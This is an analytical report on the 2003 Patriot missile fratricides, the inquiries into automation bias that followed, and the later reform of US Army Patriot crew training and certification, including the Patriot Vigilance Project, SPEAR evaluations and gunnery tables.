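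Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile. Its designers had based the criteria on the many types in use worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF probably lost power. Ground crew had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during its mission. Some power failures produced no cockpit warning, so the crew could check that the switches were set correctly and still not know that the IFF had failed.

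Mode 4's problems extended well beyond this aircraft. The Defense Science Board called its performance very poor and was puzzled that the services had not fixed a problem already seen in training exercises. According to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive, part of the trouble came from transponders receiving more queries than they could answer. The board estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures mattered.

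The procedures meant to cover for such faults had gaps. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The British board counted this as a factor, although the codes would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled every mode. The rules of engagement let a battery defend itself against an anti-radiation missile, with no further safeguard for a friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled as one. Planners had written the return routes without taking account of the batteries' positions and missile range. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

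Early reports put some of the blame on the Tornado's crew. In July 2003 Government Executive wrote that the aircraft had reportedly missed the zone cleared for friendly traffic. The British board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, and that the navigator had not switched off the IFF.

The crew that shot down the Tornado could reach its battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and had no data link, because its own battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The British board thought that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. The Defense Science Board wrote more generally that a battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone".

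The F/A-18 case shows that better communication between units does not always prevent mistaken shootdowns. The units shared reports, but each report reinforced the others' error, much as the spoken reports aboard Vincennes did. Agreement between two batteries is good evidence only if they could have made errors independently. If the same interference affected both, or if the first crew's report influenced how the second crew interpreted its screen, the second report added little evidence.

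Commanders could also have made more use of what crews were seeing. A CBS reporter who spent time in a Patriot command post described "spurious targets" that appeared as incoming ballistic missiles, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Some did not exist and others were American aircraft. Once, a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an information paper from September 2003, records that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share information about the anomalies they met. A warning about false missile tracks would have been valuable to the crews near Karbala, and would have required no new equipment and hardly any training.

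### What the inquiries said about training

The British board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was "fully trained", but it also named their training as a contributory factor. Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had practised recognising generic threats rather than Iraq's particular weapons, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. On this evidence, they erred largely by doing what they had learned to do.

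A British coroner, Andrew Walker, went further at the inquest in 2006. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that he called the deaths "entirely avoidable", found the crew inadequately trained, and criticised the siting of an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path. The coroner's and the board's findings are compatible, because the crew had completed the training that the Army required, but that requirement was too low for the job.

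The U.S. Army's board reached much the same judgement in private. Hawley quotes its reports as criticising "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment", and as calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley's account also describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", which is almost the British board's wording. This similarity is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two countries' investigators worked in parallel and shared information. The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software, but the Army's investigators had briefed it too.

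Besides taking up time, drills misled crews and their commanders about whether the crews were ready for combat, because units evaluated crews on how well they performed the routines. The U.S. Army's information paper of September 2003 reports that units concentrated so heavily on Table VIII, a crew qualification, that it limited their ability to carry out their missions. It also reports that soldiers knew little about the data they loaded into the system at start-up or how those data affected the air battle. A crew that does not know how the software defines an anti-radiation missile has little reason to suspect that a descending jet might fit the definition.

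Inexperience made this worse. Hawley's team found that the Army habitually put inexperienced people into key positions in the battery's control station and the battalion post, the two places where crews had to question the missile track on 2 April. According to Hawley, the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 war, when Patriot's reputation was at its highest. The Army board complained of a "fascination with and blind faith in technology", and an organisation with such faith would see less need for expensive operators.

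In public, the Army sounded more satisfied. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) expresses regret for the two shootdowns but describes operators as receiving "extensive training in a highly realistic, joint service environment". The improvements it lists are mostly in communications and software. In an extract that Hawley published in Field Artillery (2006), the Defense Science Board's classified report called for crews to train on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises". The Army tried to change its training along these lines, with mixed results.

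The inquiries give good reasons to think that the training was poor, but they do not show how much difference better training would have made. Nobody compared the crews that fired with crews that saw a similar track and did not fire, although the CBS reporter's account suggests that such cases existed. Four other nations deployed a total of 22 Patriot units, but neither the British board nor the Defense Science Board's published summary compares their crews' training with that of the American crews.

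The Tornado shootdown is a better argument for training than the one near Karbala. The Patriot crew had a minute, the label was about to correct itself, and the aircraft was descending towards a friendly air base. An operator who had practised with false alarms might have used that time to question the label. Near Karbala, two batteries reported the track, and it seemed to be heading for the crews. Training could have prevented the director's confusion about modes, but it is harder to see what would have led anyone to reject the track.

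### The dispute over blame

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. They had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

The F/A-18 case was more contentious. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement. The board held that the evidence available after the launch justified destroying the interceptors in flight. It is not clear whether the director received the reprimand. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone disciplined.

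Hawley considers the reprimand unjustified and thinks the board's reasoning shows hindsight bias. In both shootdowns, Hawley argues, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, encouraged by their commanders' attitude and a general overconfidence in the system. Hawley also doubts that the crew who fired on 2 April knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft. In another article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley traces the crews' failings to choices that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

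The timing supports Hawley's view. If White's father was right, the director had ten seconds to realise that a missile had left without a deliberate order to fire, conclude that a track reported by two batteries was false, and get the battery to destroy the interceptors. The flight may have lasted longer than the part White saw, but anyone who believed that an Iraqi missile was about to hit American troops had good reason to let the interceptors continue. The board may have had evidence against this conclusion, but its report is classified, and Hawley, who had access to the inquiry documents, did not find it persuasive.

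Hawley's defence that the crews "did what they had been trained to do" fits the Tornado shootdown well but is weaker for the order that caused this launch. The director brought launchers to ready without accounting for the batteries' mode, and Central Command found that someone had violated the procedures for readying them. The Army had not trained its crews to make that mistake, but it had made the mistake easy by adding, in the middle of a war, a safeguard that changed the meaning of a familiar order. The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system fires.

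The board was therefore right that the director made a serious error, but by Hawley's account it proposed to punish the wrong part of it, the failure to stop the interceptors. Stopping them would have required exceptional speed and doubt, whereas the director could have asked the batteries which mode they were in with a few words on the radio before giving the order.

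## The Army's attempt to retrain Patriot crews after 2003

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory about the shootdowns. Hawley recalls his question as "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" Boards of inquiry had already reconstructed both events, but Vane wanted to know how the Army's air-defence branch had reached a point where such mistakes were almost bound to happen. He suspected that operators were not taking in what their screens showed and had an "absolute trust in automation".

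The laboratory named its inquiry the Patriot Vigilance Project. Over the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley's team read the boards' documents, watched crews train, and interviewed people around Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of Army air defence. They briefed Vane that October. Officers responsible for Patriot then asked them to continue, and for about five more years the team tried to turn its findings into changes in design and training.

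### How the project explained the shootdowns

Hawley's 2007 causal model starts with "undisciplined automation". Patriot's designers automated functions without much regard for the operators and expected them to handle whatever the software could not. The designers gave little thought to what those tasks were, whether a person could do them, or how to train someone for them.

Tests had exposed classification errors in Patriot. Developers looked for technical fixes but never fully corrected the errors, and warnings about them did not reach the crews' courses, tactics or standing procedures. Operators in 2003 therefore had little idea which of the system's classifications to doubt. Patriot's reputation after the 1991 war let users go on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

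The model also includes the rote drills and the inexperienced soldiers in key posts. The psychologists Gary Klein and Linda Pierce call the false confidence that such drills produce "experiosclerosis". Hawley argues that automation bias was the likely result by the time the war began.

The model is plausible, and the boards' findings support several of its links. But Hawley worked it out after the fact from two failures, and crews with the same culture and drills also intercepted nine ballistic missiles. The model can therefore explain why a crew would tend to accept a false label, but not how often this would happen or how much each link contributed. Hawley concedes a similar limit for the whole field, whose researchers are good at predicting the kinds of error people will make but poor at predicting their number and timing. He had drafted a paper on these dangers in 1992, which weakens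 the charge of hindsight. A warrant officer on the Army's investigation told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot", although Hawley is the only source for that remark.

The team recommended that the Army rework the roles of software, operators and command posts so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and that it require more expertise of crews. The Defense Science Board endorsed both ideas a month later. In extracts that Hawley quotes, it called for a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy in place of a fully automated one, and for simulators that could expose crews to "unbriefed surprises".

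These proposals depend on each other. Operators who recognise a false track need a control that can stop the shot, and the more control they have, the more they need to know to use it well. Weapon Safe, which makes the system wait for an operator's consent, is a safeguard only if the operator has some basis for refusing. According to the Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that every design change they worked on created a further need for training.

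### A course in judgement

The new training started from Klein's account of how experts decide under time pressure. Klein found that they notice cues, recognise a familiar pattern, recall the action that goes with it, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work. They rarely list the options, score them and pick the best, as military textbooks describe. Testing an action this way relies on a mental model, an internal picture of how the system and the air battle fit together.

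This account also explains how a crew can make a wrong decision quickly and confidently. A fast object descending towards the radar matches the pattern of an anti-radiation missile, and the action that goes with that pattern is to fire. Training therefore has to teach crews many patterns, and enough about how the machine works to doubt a match.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, set out the theory. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, turned it into advice for unit commanders. Both papers took their basic method from the Navy researchers behind TADMUS. Training designers analyse the job, list the skills it needs and turn them into learning objectives. They script events that force trainees to use those skills, and decide in advance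 what counts as acceptable performance. After each run, an instructor works out why the crew made mistakes, explains the reasons immediately, and has them try again.

If the objective is for a crew to question a missile track that only one radar can see, the script needs such a track, other radars that show nothing, and a battalion post that answers when the crew calls. The evaluator records whether the crew asked before firing, and whether they would still have had time to fire if the missile had been real. If the crew shoots down a friendly jet, the instructor has to show them afterwards which cue they missed and why it mattered, not just tell them what they hit.

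Much of the unit training that Hawley and colleagues had observed was closer to free play. Crews worked through a scenario without close supervision and got little useful feedback. Evaluators checked individual tasks, but a trainee could pass them all and still be "clueless" about how to fight the air battle. Courses ended on a fixed date whether or not everyone had reached the standard. Crews also came to recognise the scenarios. Hawley and Mares estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because people start playing to beat it.

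The redesigned training would begin with routine expertise. Trainees would learn the equipment and the basic ideas individually, then form crews and practise battles in which nearly everything is what it appears to be. Hawley and Mares would still call a crew that can do this reliably a novice crew, and people they interviewed called the Army's entry-level crew qualification a "learners permit".

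The next stage is adaptive expertise, in which the same crew stays together and meets steadily less familiar scenarios, with an expert giving feedback each time. Crew members have to learn to notice when a situation is no longer ordinary and they need to come off mental "cruise control". Hawley and Mares also suggest borrowing crew resource management from aviation, which teaches people to share information, divide up work and back each other up. Hawley later called the cases that build adaptive expertise "tough cases", which stretch trainees' abilities and the depth of their understanding of the system. Trainees have to be allowed to fail at them. Klein and Pierce criticised the Army's habit of moving people gently from easy tasks to harder ones while sparing them mistakes, because people correct their mental models by making mistakes.

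This order is risky because months of straightforward battles, in which the software is always right, could build the trust that the second stage has to undo. Hawley and colleagues questioned whether operators can learn the job at all on a highly automated console, because it does much of the work for them and may hide the information from which experts learn patterns. They left open whether trainees should start on something less automated.

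They also wanted crews to learn how reliable the software is, why it fails, and which conditions make failure likely, so that operators could trust it in some situations and check it in others. To teach this, the Army would first have to test Patriot hard enough to find out where it fails, and then be "brutally honest" about the results. Hawley and colleagues were not sure that even well-prepared operators could make such fine distinctions during a battle.

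Hawley and Mares also saw a need for instructors who had recent console experience and could teach. These instructors would coach crews far more closely than in the Navy's guided debrief, where the team mostly diagnoses its own errors. If the Army's system produced few experts, few people would be qualified to train the next ones, and operational crews would need those same people.

Patriot crews also qualified with far less practice than expertise was thought to require. Hawley and Mares cite a rule from the psychologist Donald Norman that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Norman equates this with two years of full-time work, but at 40 hours a week it would take about 29 months without a holiday. This is a rule of thumb from other skills, and nobody seems to have measured it for Patriot. American officers could qualify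 to run a battery's console after about eight months, and enlisted operators after about nine. Israel required at least 31 months for a Patriot control officer, and American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months.

The Israeli comparison slightly overstates the amount of training in the longer programme, because the 31 months include three months of general officer training and about 16 months of service in a unit between courses. But American officers had only around four months in a unit, so the gap was widest in experience on the job. Hawley and colleagues acknowledge that neither comparison shows that longer preparation prevents mistaken engagements, and they treat the right length as a question for research.

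### Why rehearsing 2003 is not enough

Hawley and Mares warn against simulating only the two failures of 2003, a Tornado that looked like an anti-radiation missile and a false ballistic missile, although that is the obvious way to follow the Defense Science Board's advice. These are two examples from a large class of possible failures, and the next war will produce others.

The engineer Jens Rasmussen observed that an abnormal event gradually becomes normal once trainers add it to a programme. Crews learn the false-missile scenario as they learned the old drills. They recognise the setup, carry out the approved response and pass. This adds to their routine expertise, but the rehearsed response may not help if the software instead loses a friendly aircraft's track and gives the aircraft a new one with the wrong identity.

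The frequency of false missiles in training also matters, because a crew that meets one in every exercise will come to expect one and may hesitate over a real missile. Hawley and Mares describe the aim as a narrow path between blind faith and "wholesale mistrust". Exercises could help keep crews on that path by including plenty of odd-looking tracks that turn out to be real threats, so that neither firing nor holding fire becomes the safe answer in training.

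Crews cannot practise on faults that nobody has discovered, so the best option is to train them on a wide variety of known faults and hope that they carry the habit of checking over to new ones. Whether they will is the least certain part of the design, and the project's reports cite research on other kinds of teams, not results from Patriot crews, to support it.

### What the Army adopted

Working with the Army's air-defence school, the team assembled training equipment, wrote sample lessons, recruited skilled soldiers as instructors and tried out the programme with members of an operational Patriot unit. Hawley's Armed Forces Journal article reports that the training was effective and well received. The article gives no scores and mentions no comparison group, so the demonstration is better evidence that a unit could run such training than that crews would make fewer mistakes.

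Afterwards the Army made the stand-alone training equipment available to units, but it did little to adopt coached practice, which the team thought was the most important part. Hawley points to decades of military research in which the design of instruction often mattered more than the realism of the simulator.

Part of the explanation is administrative. When a test exposes a fault in Army equipment, the programme's manager must produce a plan to fix it before the Army releases the equipment to units. In 2007 Hawley found no such requirement for training problems. The Army's independent evaluator could report a problem to the commands that ran schools and units, but believed it had no authority to demand a plan from them. Failures labelled "training issues" therefore tended to go unfixed. Hawley's review of old Patriot assessments found that officials had often used the label to play down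 human errors, and that nobody had dealt with most of the problems it was applied to. The habits also persisted. While preparing a unit for the software test of 2005 and 2006, trainers completed the scheduled events even though crews were missing their performance targets.

By 2017 Hawley saw real improvements. The most important, in his view, was that the Army now accepted Patriot could be wrong. The Army had also added oversight of firing decisions to the chain of command. Instructors taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track, and training included incidents like those of 2003.

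According to Hawley, however, courses were not much longer, and most of the changes were additions to old curricula. Crews still left air-battle posts before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met something they had not trained for. Such failures would be expected if the Army had followed the easy part of the advice, adding known anomalies to training, but neglected the part that takes longer. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's test director, had also reported after an earlier test that Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

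The Army does not seem to have publicly answered these criticisms point by point. Its recent statements about the Patriot force have mostly been about the number of units and soldiers, which affects the problem indirectly.

### Rotation and the strain on the force

Hawley's team found that Patriot units were "very turbulent places", with people constantly arriving and leaving. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan caused some of this turnover, but much of it came from the Army's normal personnel system, which reassigns soldiers for reasons unrelated to their skill at the console. Better courses cannot make up for this turnover if soldiers leave soon after they become proficient.

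When a job takes a long time to learn, keeping people in it moderately longer greatly increases the share who can do it well. Suppose operators arrive at a steady rate, start with no experience and need 29 months to become entry-level experts. If they leave the console three years after starting, about a fifth of those serving at any moment will be experts, and a randomly chosen pair has a 35% chance of including at least one. If they stay for five years, about half will be experts and the chance rises to 77%. The three-year and five-year tours are hypothetical.

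Hawley and colleagues proposed copying Army aviation, where warrant officers remain pilots for their whole careers while commissioned officers move on to staff jobs and command. Teaching crews to coordinate could be a cheaper way to reduce the effect of turnover on teamwork, though it would not replace the knowledge of the system lost when someone leaves. Hawley and Mares cite Army research in which such training worked as well for aircrews as keeping the same crews together.

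Heavy deployment makes retraining crews harder. In mid-2025 General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, called Patriot "our most stressed force element", the defence news site TWZ reported. The Army had 15 Patriot battalions, 14 of them available, and one had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. Some years earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that more than half of the force was deployed, stationed abroad or preparing to deploy. Crews back from deployment may have time to practise but lack working equipment. The auditors also found that late repairs were cutting into soldiers' training, according to Shephard Media's *Patriot maintenance delays hindering US Army training*.

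The Army's main response is to expand. Army Times' *Army plans to grow Patriot battalions, plus one for Guam* (2025) describes a plan for 18 battalions, plus a mixed unit on Guam. More battalions should eventually make deployments shorter or rarer. At first, though, each new one will have to take experienced operators from existing units and fill its other posts with novices. Recruitment also limits the pace of expansion, as Lieutenant General Daniel Karbler, then head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, acknowledged in Defense Daily's *Army Plans To Create More Patriot Units, But Faces Recruitment Challenges*.

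War with Iran has given American crews far more combat experience than their predecessors had. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* reported in August 2026 that the command responsible for air defence in the Middle East had brought down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months. Patriot crews stopped only nine missiles in 2003, though the newer total presumably includes kills by other systems. Such experience must make crews faster and more confident. Crews learn less reliably from it to question whether a target is hostile, because most of the targets really were hostile and no instructor is there to explain a near miss.

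The command's senior warrant officer, Noel Del Real, told Aviation Week that soldiers accept they are the enemy's first target and go into a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode". This partly answers Vane's question, since danger keeps people alert, but watching for an attack is different from watching for the software's mistakes. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired because they believed a missile was heading for them, and a crew that expects to be attacked may be even more likely to believe this.

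A change to the Army's job structure could affect how much time operators have to learn. In 2006, more than half of the 19-week course for enlisted Patriot console operators covered maintenance. The U.S. Army's *Establishment of Military Occupational Specialty (MOS) 14W* (2026) creates a specialist repairer for Patriot and other air-defence systems, which the Army planned to launch on 1 October 2026 with about 300 soldiers. The military news site Task & Purpose reports that the repairers will work alongside the existing operator-maintainers and perhaps replace some of them. *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (Terrill, 2026) instead describes a merger of the two existing Patriot specialties. If the repairers take over maintenance, the Army could give operators more air-battle practice without lengthening their course. If the specialties merge, the same soldiers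 may have to learn to operate and repair several systems, which would leave less time to practise judging tracks.

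## How Patriot crews are trained and certified

Patriot soldiers learn the basics at the Army's air-defence school, which moved from Fort Bliss to Fort Sill in Oklahoma. They learn to fight as a crew after joining a unit. Certification is the formal judgement, based on set exercises, that a crew may operate the weapon or deploy with it, and crews earn it in stages.

In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) describe this system as it stood in the mid-2010s. They interviewed 55 trainers and leaders for the Army Research Institute and watched two battalions certify for missions abroad. They were looking for gaps that a new desktop trainer could fill, but they also describe training in Patriot units as more intense than in most of the Army.

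### Three routes to the console

Enlisted operators took a 20-week course, only a week longer than in 2006. They learned to set up the equipment, report its condition, maintain its communications and identification systems, and apply basic tactics. In the later phases they worked at the consoles, on real equipment and in simulators. Most graduates then went to other jobs in a battery or battalion rather than straight to a console.

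Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, started with far more experience. The Army picked them from sergeants who had done well on Patriot. Graves and colleagues met four of them near the end of the course, and each had served 6 to 11 years in the enlisted ranks. The course lasted 35 weeks, but only six or seven covered tactics. To graduate, students had to score at least 80% on every exam and on a simulated air battle.

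New lieutenants had the shortest course, at 18 to 19 weeks, and few had worked in air defence before. They spent about the first six weeks on leadership and general military skills, and the other 12 on air-defence weapons, including short-range ones. Most of them would not join a Patriot unit, so instructors only familiarised them with the tactical control officer's job, even though this is the officer who protects friendly aircraft.

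Experienced soldiers had two further courses. In the ten-week Master Gunner course, which 72% of students passed, sergeants learned to design and run gunnery training. The six-week Top Gun course is for officers and warrant officers. According to the U.S. Army's *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course*, it grew out of recurring problems in the Iraq war and feedback from commanders. Graduates learn mainly to plan missile defences and advise commanders, so the course provides expert support for crews more than it improves skill at the console.

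### Twelve gunnery tables

In the unit, soldiers work through twelve "gunnery tables", which are groups of tasks in order of difficulty. The simulated air battles have their own scale, the Reticle Aim Levels, which keeps crews from attempting battles beyond their skill. Hawley and Mares reproduce one battalion's programme from the 2000s:

| Tables | Who takes the test | Hardest air battle | Deadline after arrival |
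|---|---|---|---|
| I–IV, basic | Individuals | Level 5, low intensity | 90 days |
| V–VIII, intermediate | Crews, by day | Level 11, medium intensity | 180 days |
| IX–XII, advanced | Crews, at night | Level 16, high intensity | 270 days |

Table I covers setting up, starting and packing away the equipment. Soldiers learn the switches, symbols and data displays in Table II and fight their first simple battles in Table III. Table IV tests all of this and also covers truck maintenance and a driving licence. New operators were supposed to arrive from school already at Table IV standard, but unit trainers told Hawley and Mares that the new operators generally fell short. Air-battle skills also fade quickly, so Hawley and Mares thought new arrivals would benefit from repeating the basics anyway.

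A master evaluator at Fort Hood told the military news service DVIDS that Table VIII matters most to a unit because it qualifies the unit to deploy. One battalion there spent several weeks living and working in a mock deployment before it passed. *Missile Defense Certification* (Biggs, 2008), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives the rules for staying certified. Crews repeat Table VIII every 180 days until they pass Table XII, which they then repeat every year. A battery needs at least two certified crews for its control station, plus others for the radar, power plant, launchers and reloading. A battery that falls below this minimum loses its certification.

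Only two of Table VIII's seven tasks involve fighting, one against aircraft and one against ballistic missiles. The other five, which a battery also needs, are scouting a site, moving the battery, setting it up, reloading missiles and running a command post. Because much of the table covers handling equipment, passing it is little evidence of how well a crew judges a doubtful track.

The brigade runs the test and usually borrows evaluators from a sister battalion. This gives the evaluators some independence, but they belong to the same brigade, and units need passes to count as ready. Hawley and Mares urged commanders to protect the integrity of evaluations with the slogan "No rubber rulers!" and warned against confusing a certified crew with a fully qualified one.

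Crews train on several kinds of simulator. The Patriot Conduct of Fire Trainer has copies of the consoles and runs the weapon's own software. Another trainer is built into the real control station, so crews can practise at their own consoles. A table-top version runs on computers. The real software makes the switches and displays realistic, but it does not automatically reproduce errors caused by messy radar signals or interference.

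### What a passing score measures

Biggs reproduces an evaluator's scoring sheet for the air battle. The crew starts with 200 points and needs 140 to pass.

| Error | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Engaging a friendly aircraft through crew error | 61 each |
| Letting a hostile aircraft or missile reach a defended site through crew error | 30 each |
| Entering wrong data in one of the key displays | 30 each |
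| Switching an airspace measure on or off more than 30 seconds late | 30 each |
| Missing a required step | 6 each |
| Doing a step incorrectly | 3 each |

A crew that engages one friendly aircraft scores 139 points and fails the test, even if it does everything else perfectly. A crew can let two hostile missiles through and still pass if it makes no other mistake. The sheet therefore penalises both errors that a fair test has to measure, and penalises fratricide more heavily. Graves and colleagues, by contrast, thought a fratricide "pales in comparison" with letting through a weapon of mass destruction aimed at troops or a city.

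The sheet is better in this respect than the Army-wide list of tasks that Biggs also reproduces. That list has 14 measures for air-defence engagements, such as the time taken to reload and the percentage of enemy aircraft destroyed, but none counts friendly aircraft that the defenders shot down. The closest is a yes-or-no question about whether the crew followed the rules of engagement. By Central Command's account, the crew that shot down the Tornado did follow them, so the answer would have been yes.

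Evaluators could score the same case differently, because they deduct the 61 points only for "crew error". If the software labels a friendly jet as a missile and the crew follows its procedures correctly, a strict evaluator would fail the crew, but a lenient one might blame the software and deduct nothing. The penalty also cannot apply unless the scenario includes a friendly aircraft that looks hostile.

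Crews earn little credit on the sheet for being suspicious. It includes reporting any unusual track to the command post, as a doubtful crew should, but crews lose at most six points for skipping this. They lose five times as many for wrong data. That penalty is reasonable, because the data affect how the software identifies aircraft, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded its Mode 1 codes. But a crew can pass comfortably without ever questioning a label, as long as no label turns out to be wrong.

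Evaluators also ask questions from a guide that covers anti-radiation missiles, slow targets, the rules for self-defence, and "lame duck" aircraft, which return with damaged or faulty equipment. These are sensible topics after 2003, but a good answer shows only that someone knows the procedure, and it is harder to notice in the middle of a battle that the procedure applies.

Biggs's main complaint was about records. The Navy stored the results of each ship's training events in a database, and Biggs recommended that the Patriot force find a similar system and keep results for individual units. Two units with the same certificate may differ a good deal in experience. More importantly for this report, without records nobody can check whether crews that scored well later misidentified fewer aircraft.

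### Certification for a mission

Before a battalion goes overseas, a team from the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, a senior air-defence headquarters, tests it. The Army calls the test Standardized Patriot Evaluation and Assessment Reporting (SPEAR). In the mid-2010s the team consisted of a small permanent staff, retired Patriot specialists who ran the simulation, and expert warrant officers and sergeants borrowed from other battalions.

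Crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. The team set them in the region where the battalion was going, with the terrain, likely enemy and rules of engagement the crews would face there. Role players acted as higher headquarters. Evaluators sat in the control stations, followed the simulation on their own screens and listened to the radio. Some battles included broken equipment or failing communications, and in others the crews wore chemical-protection suits.

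Graves and colleagues were impressed that the people running the simulation could add an event within moments of an evaluator asking for one, or change the battle in response to what crews said on the radio. Crews and evaluators reviewed each battle, and the team adjusted later ones so that crews could practise whatever had gone wrong. The process could take up to two weeks, sometimes with a break for the battalion to practise on its own. This is much closer to the coached practice Hawley's team had asked for than to the free play it had seen in units a decade earlier.

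Crews did not find SPEAR evaluations easy. Akridge (2012), in *4-3 ADA excels at SPEAR evaluation*, describes a battalion that fought nine battles in three days and earned the command's highest SPEAR score in seven years. Even in that battalion, not all command-post crews passed the standard test at the first attempt; 93% did, and one crew passed at the advanced level on its first attempt. A sergeant said that SPEARs in earlier units had "always ended badly". Akridge was writing for the brigade's public affairs office, so this battalion is hardly typical.

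The Army also made SPEAR easier to run. *New complex aids air defense artillery training* (Robertson, 2014) reports that one battalion put its headquarters and battery posts together on a single site at Fort Sill instead of dispersing them in the field, so evaluators could watch everyone more efficiently. But crews a few metres apart get less practice with the real radio links between distant units, and poor links contributed to the Tornado's loss. Simulated communication failures make up for some of the lost practice.

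Most of the training Graves and colleagues saw was realistic but still tested procedure. Apart from choosing which task to do first, crews faced a real decision only once or twice a day, or in about every second battle. If a crew did badly, the team often repeated the scenario or ran a close variation, and the crew tended to repeat the steps it knew. Graves and colleagues wrote that "the end goal was doing it right, not necessarily understanding why it was right".

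Patriot experts rarely agreed on every aspect of how crews should think through a battle. Their disagreement makes crews' judgement hard to grade and probably helps explain why certification relies on procedures, which evaluators can mark consistently.

Some missions also had strict local rules that told crews exactly when to ask a higher headquarters for permission, which left crews with fewer decisions to practise. These rules may still reduce fratricide, but only if the people giving permission can recognise a bad track, which they failed to do near Karbala in 2003.

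Even a long evaluation includes too few decisions for evaluators to reliably tell a careful crew from a careless one. Ten days of SPEAR would include 10 to 20 real decisions, many of them about faults or reloading. Suppose, for illustration, that five involve a friendly aircraft that the software has mislabelled, and that a crew wrongly shoots in one such case out of ten. That crew would get through all five without a mistake 59% of the time. Evaluators would need dozens of cases per crew to measure an error rate of that size with any confidence.

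### Who filled the posts

The Army expects a lieutenant or warrant officer to serve as control officer and a sergeant or staff sergeant as the assistant. On their visits, Graves and colleagues saw only lieutenants at the control officer's console. At the assistant's console they saw specialists, who rank below sergeants, and in one case a private in the second-lowest enlisted grade regularly did the job. Several warrant officers said they had been control officers, so the researchers may have missed some experienced crews. Still, their observations match what Hawley's team had found about ten years earlier.

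Each battery also had a trainer, who prepared newcomers and ran the lower tables as an extra duty, not an official post. Most trainers were senior first lieutenants or sergeants, and some had passed the Master Gunner course. One held the rank of specialist and got the job because of high turnover and a "knack for teaching". Many had little or no preparation for the role and relied on their own experience, whatever material the unit had, or lessons they wrote themselves. Some commanders carefully picked their best people, though they were not required to.

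Crews therefore did most of their early practice under people who were not much more experienced than they were. They met the Army's experts mainly during SPEAR, shortly before deployment, when there was little time to change how they thought.

### Exercise hours and watch hours

Ten days of SPEAR battles give a crew 10 to 30 hours of dense action. A deployed battery with only two control-station crews, the minimum, has to keep each on watch for 12 hours a day, or 360 hours in a 30-day month. With three crews on eight-hour shifts, each crew is still on watch for 240 hours. In most deployments, nearly all of this time passes without a threat.

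Crews therefore arrive with plenty of practice at fighting a battle they know is about to start, but little practice at noticing the start of one after hours of quiet. An exercise battle of 20 to 45 minutes ends at about the point where people would begin to lose effective attention even on an unchanging display, and a SPEAR display changes constantly.

Some units test crews while they are on duty. *Senior air defense Soldiers stress crews during evaluations* (Banzhaf, 2017) describes evaluators who walked in on a deployed battalion's operations crew just after its night shift began and tested it for five to six hours. This is more realistic than a scheduled exercise because the crew is at its normal post and has had no time to prepare, although this crew recognised the evaluators and knew at once that it was about to be tested. One evaluator said the aim was to help crews streamline their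 procedures.

To test vigilance itself, an evaluator would have to add a false track late in a quiet shift without telling the crew. Doing this on a live system would be dangerous, because the crew might fire a real missile at the track or later dismiss a real threat as another test. A simulator would be safe, but a crew would have to spend a whole shift there to produce one or two useful observations. Evaluators understandably prefer dense battles, but these do not test vigilance, which General Vane had asked about in 2004.

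Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses*, from August 2026, calls the fighting in the Middle East the largest air and missile defence battle in American history. The dense battles of SPEAR probably prepare crews there well, but crews in quieter places still do most of their work in front of a nearly empty screen.

### A different course for Ukrainian crews

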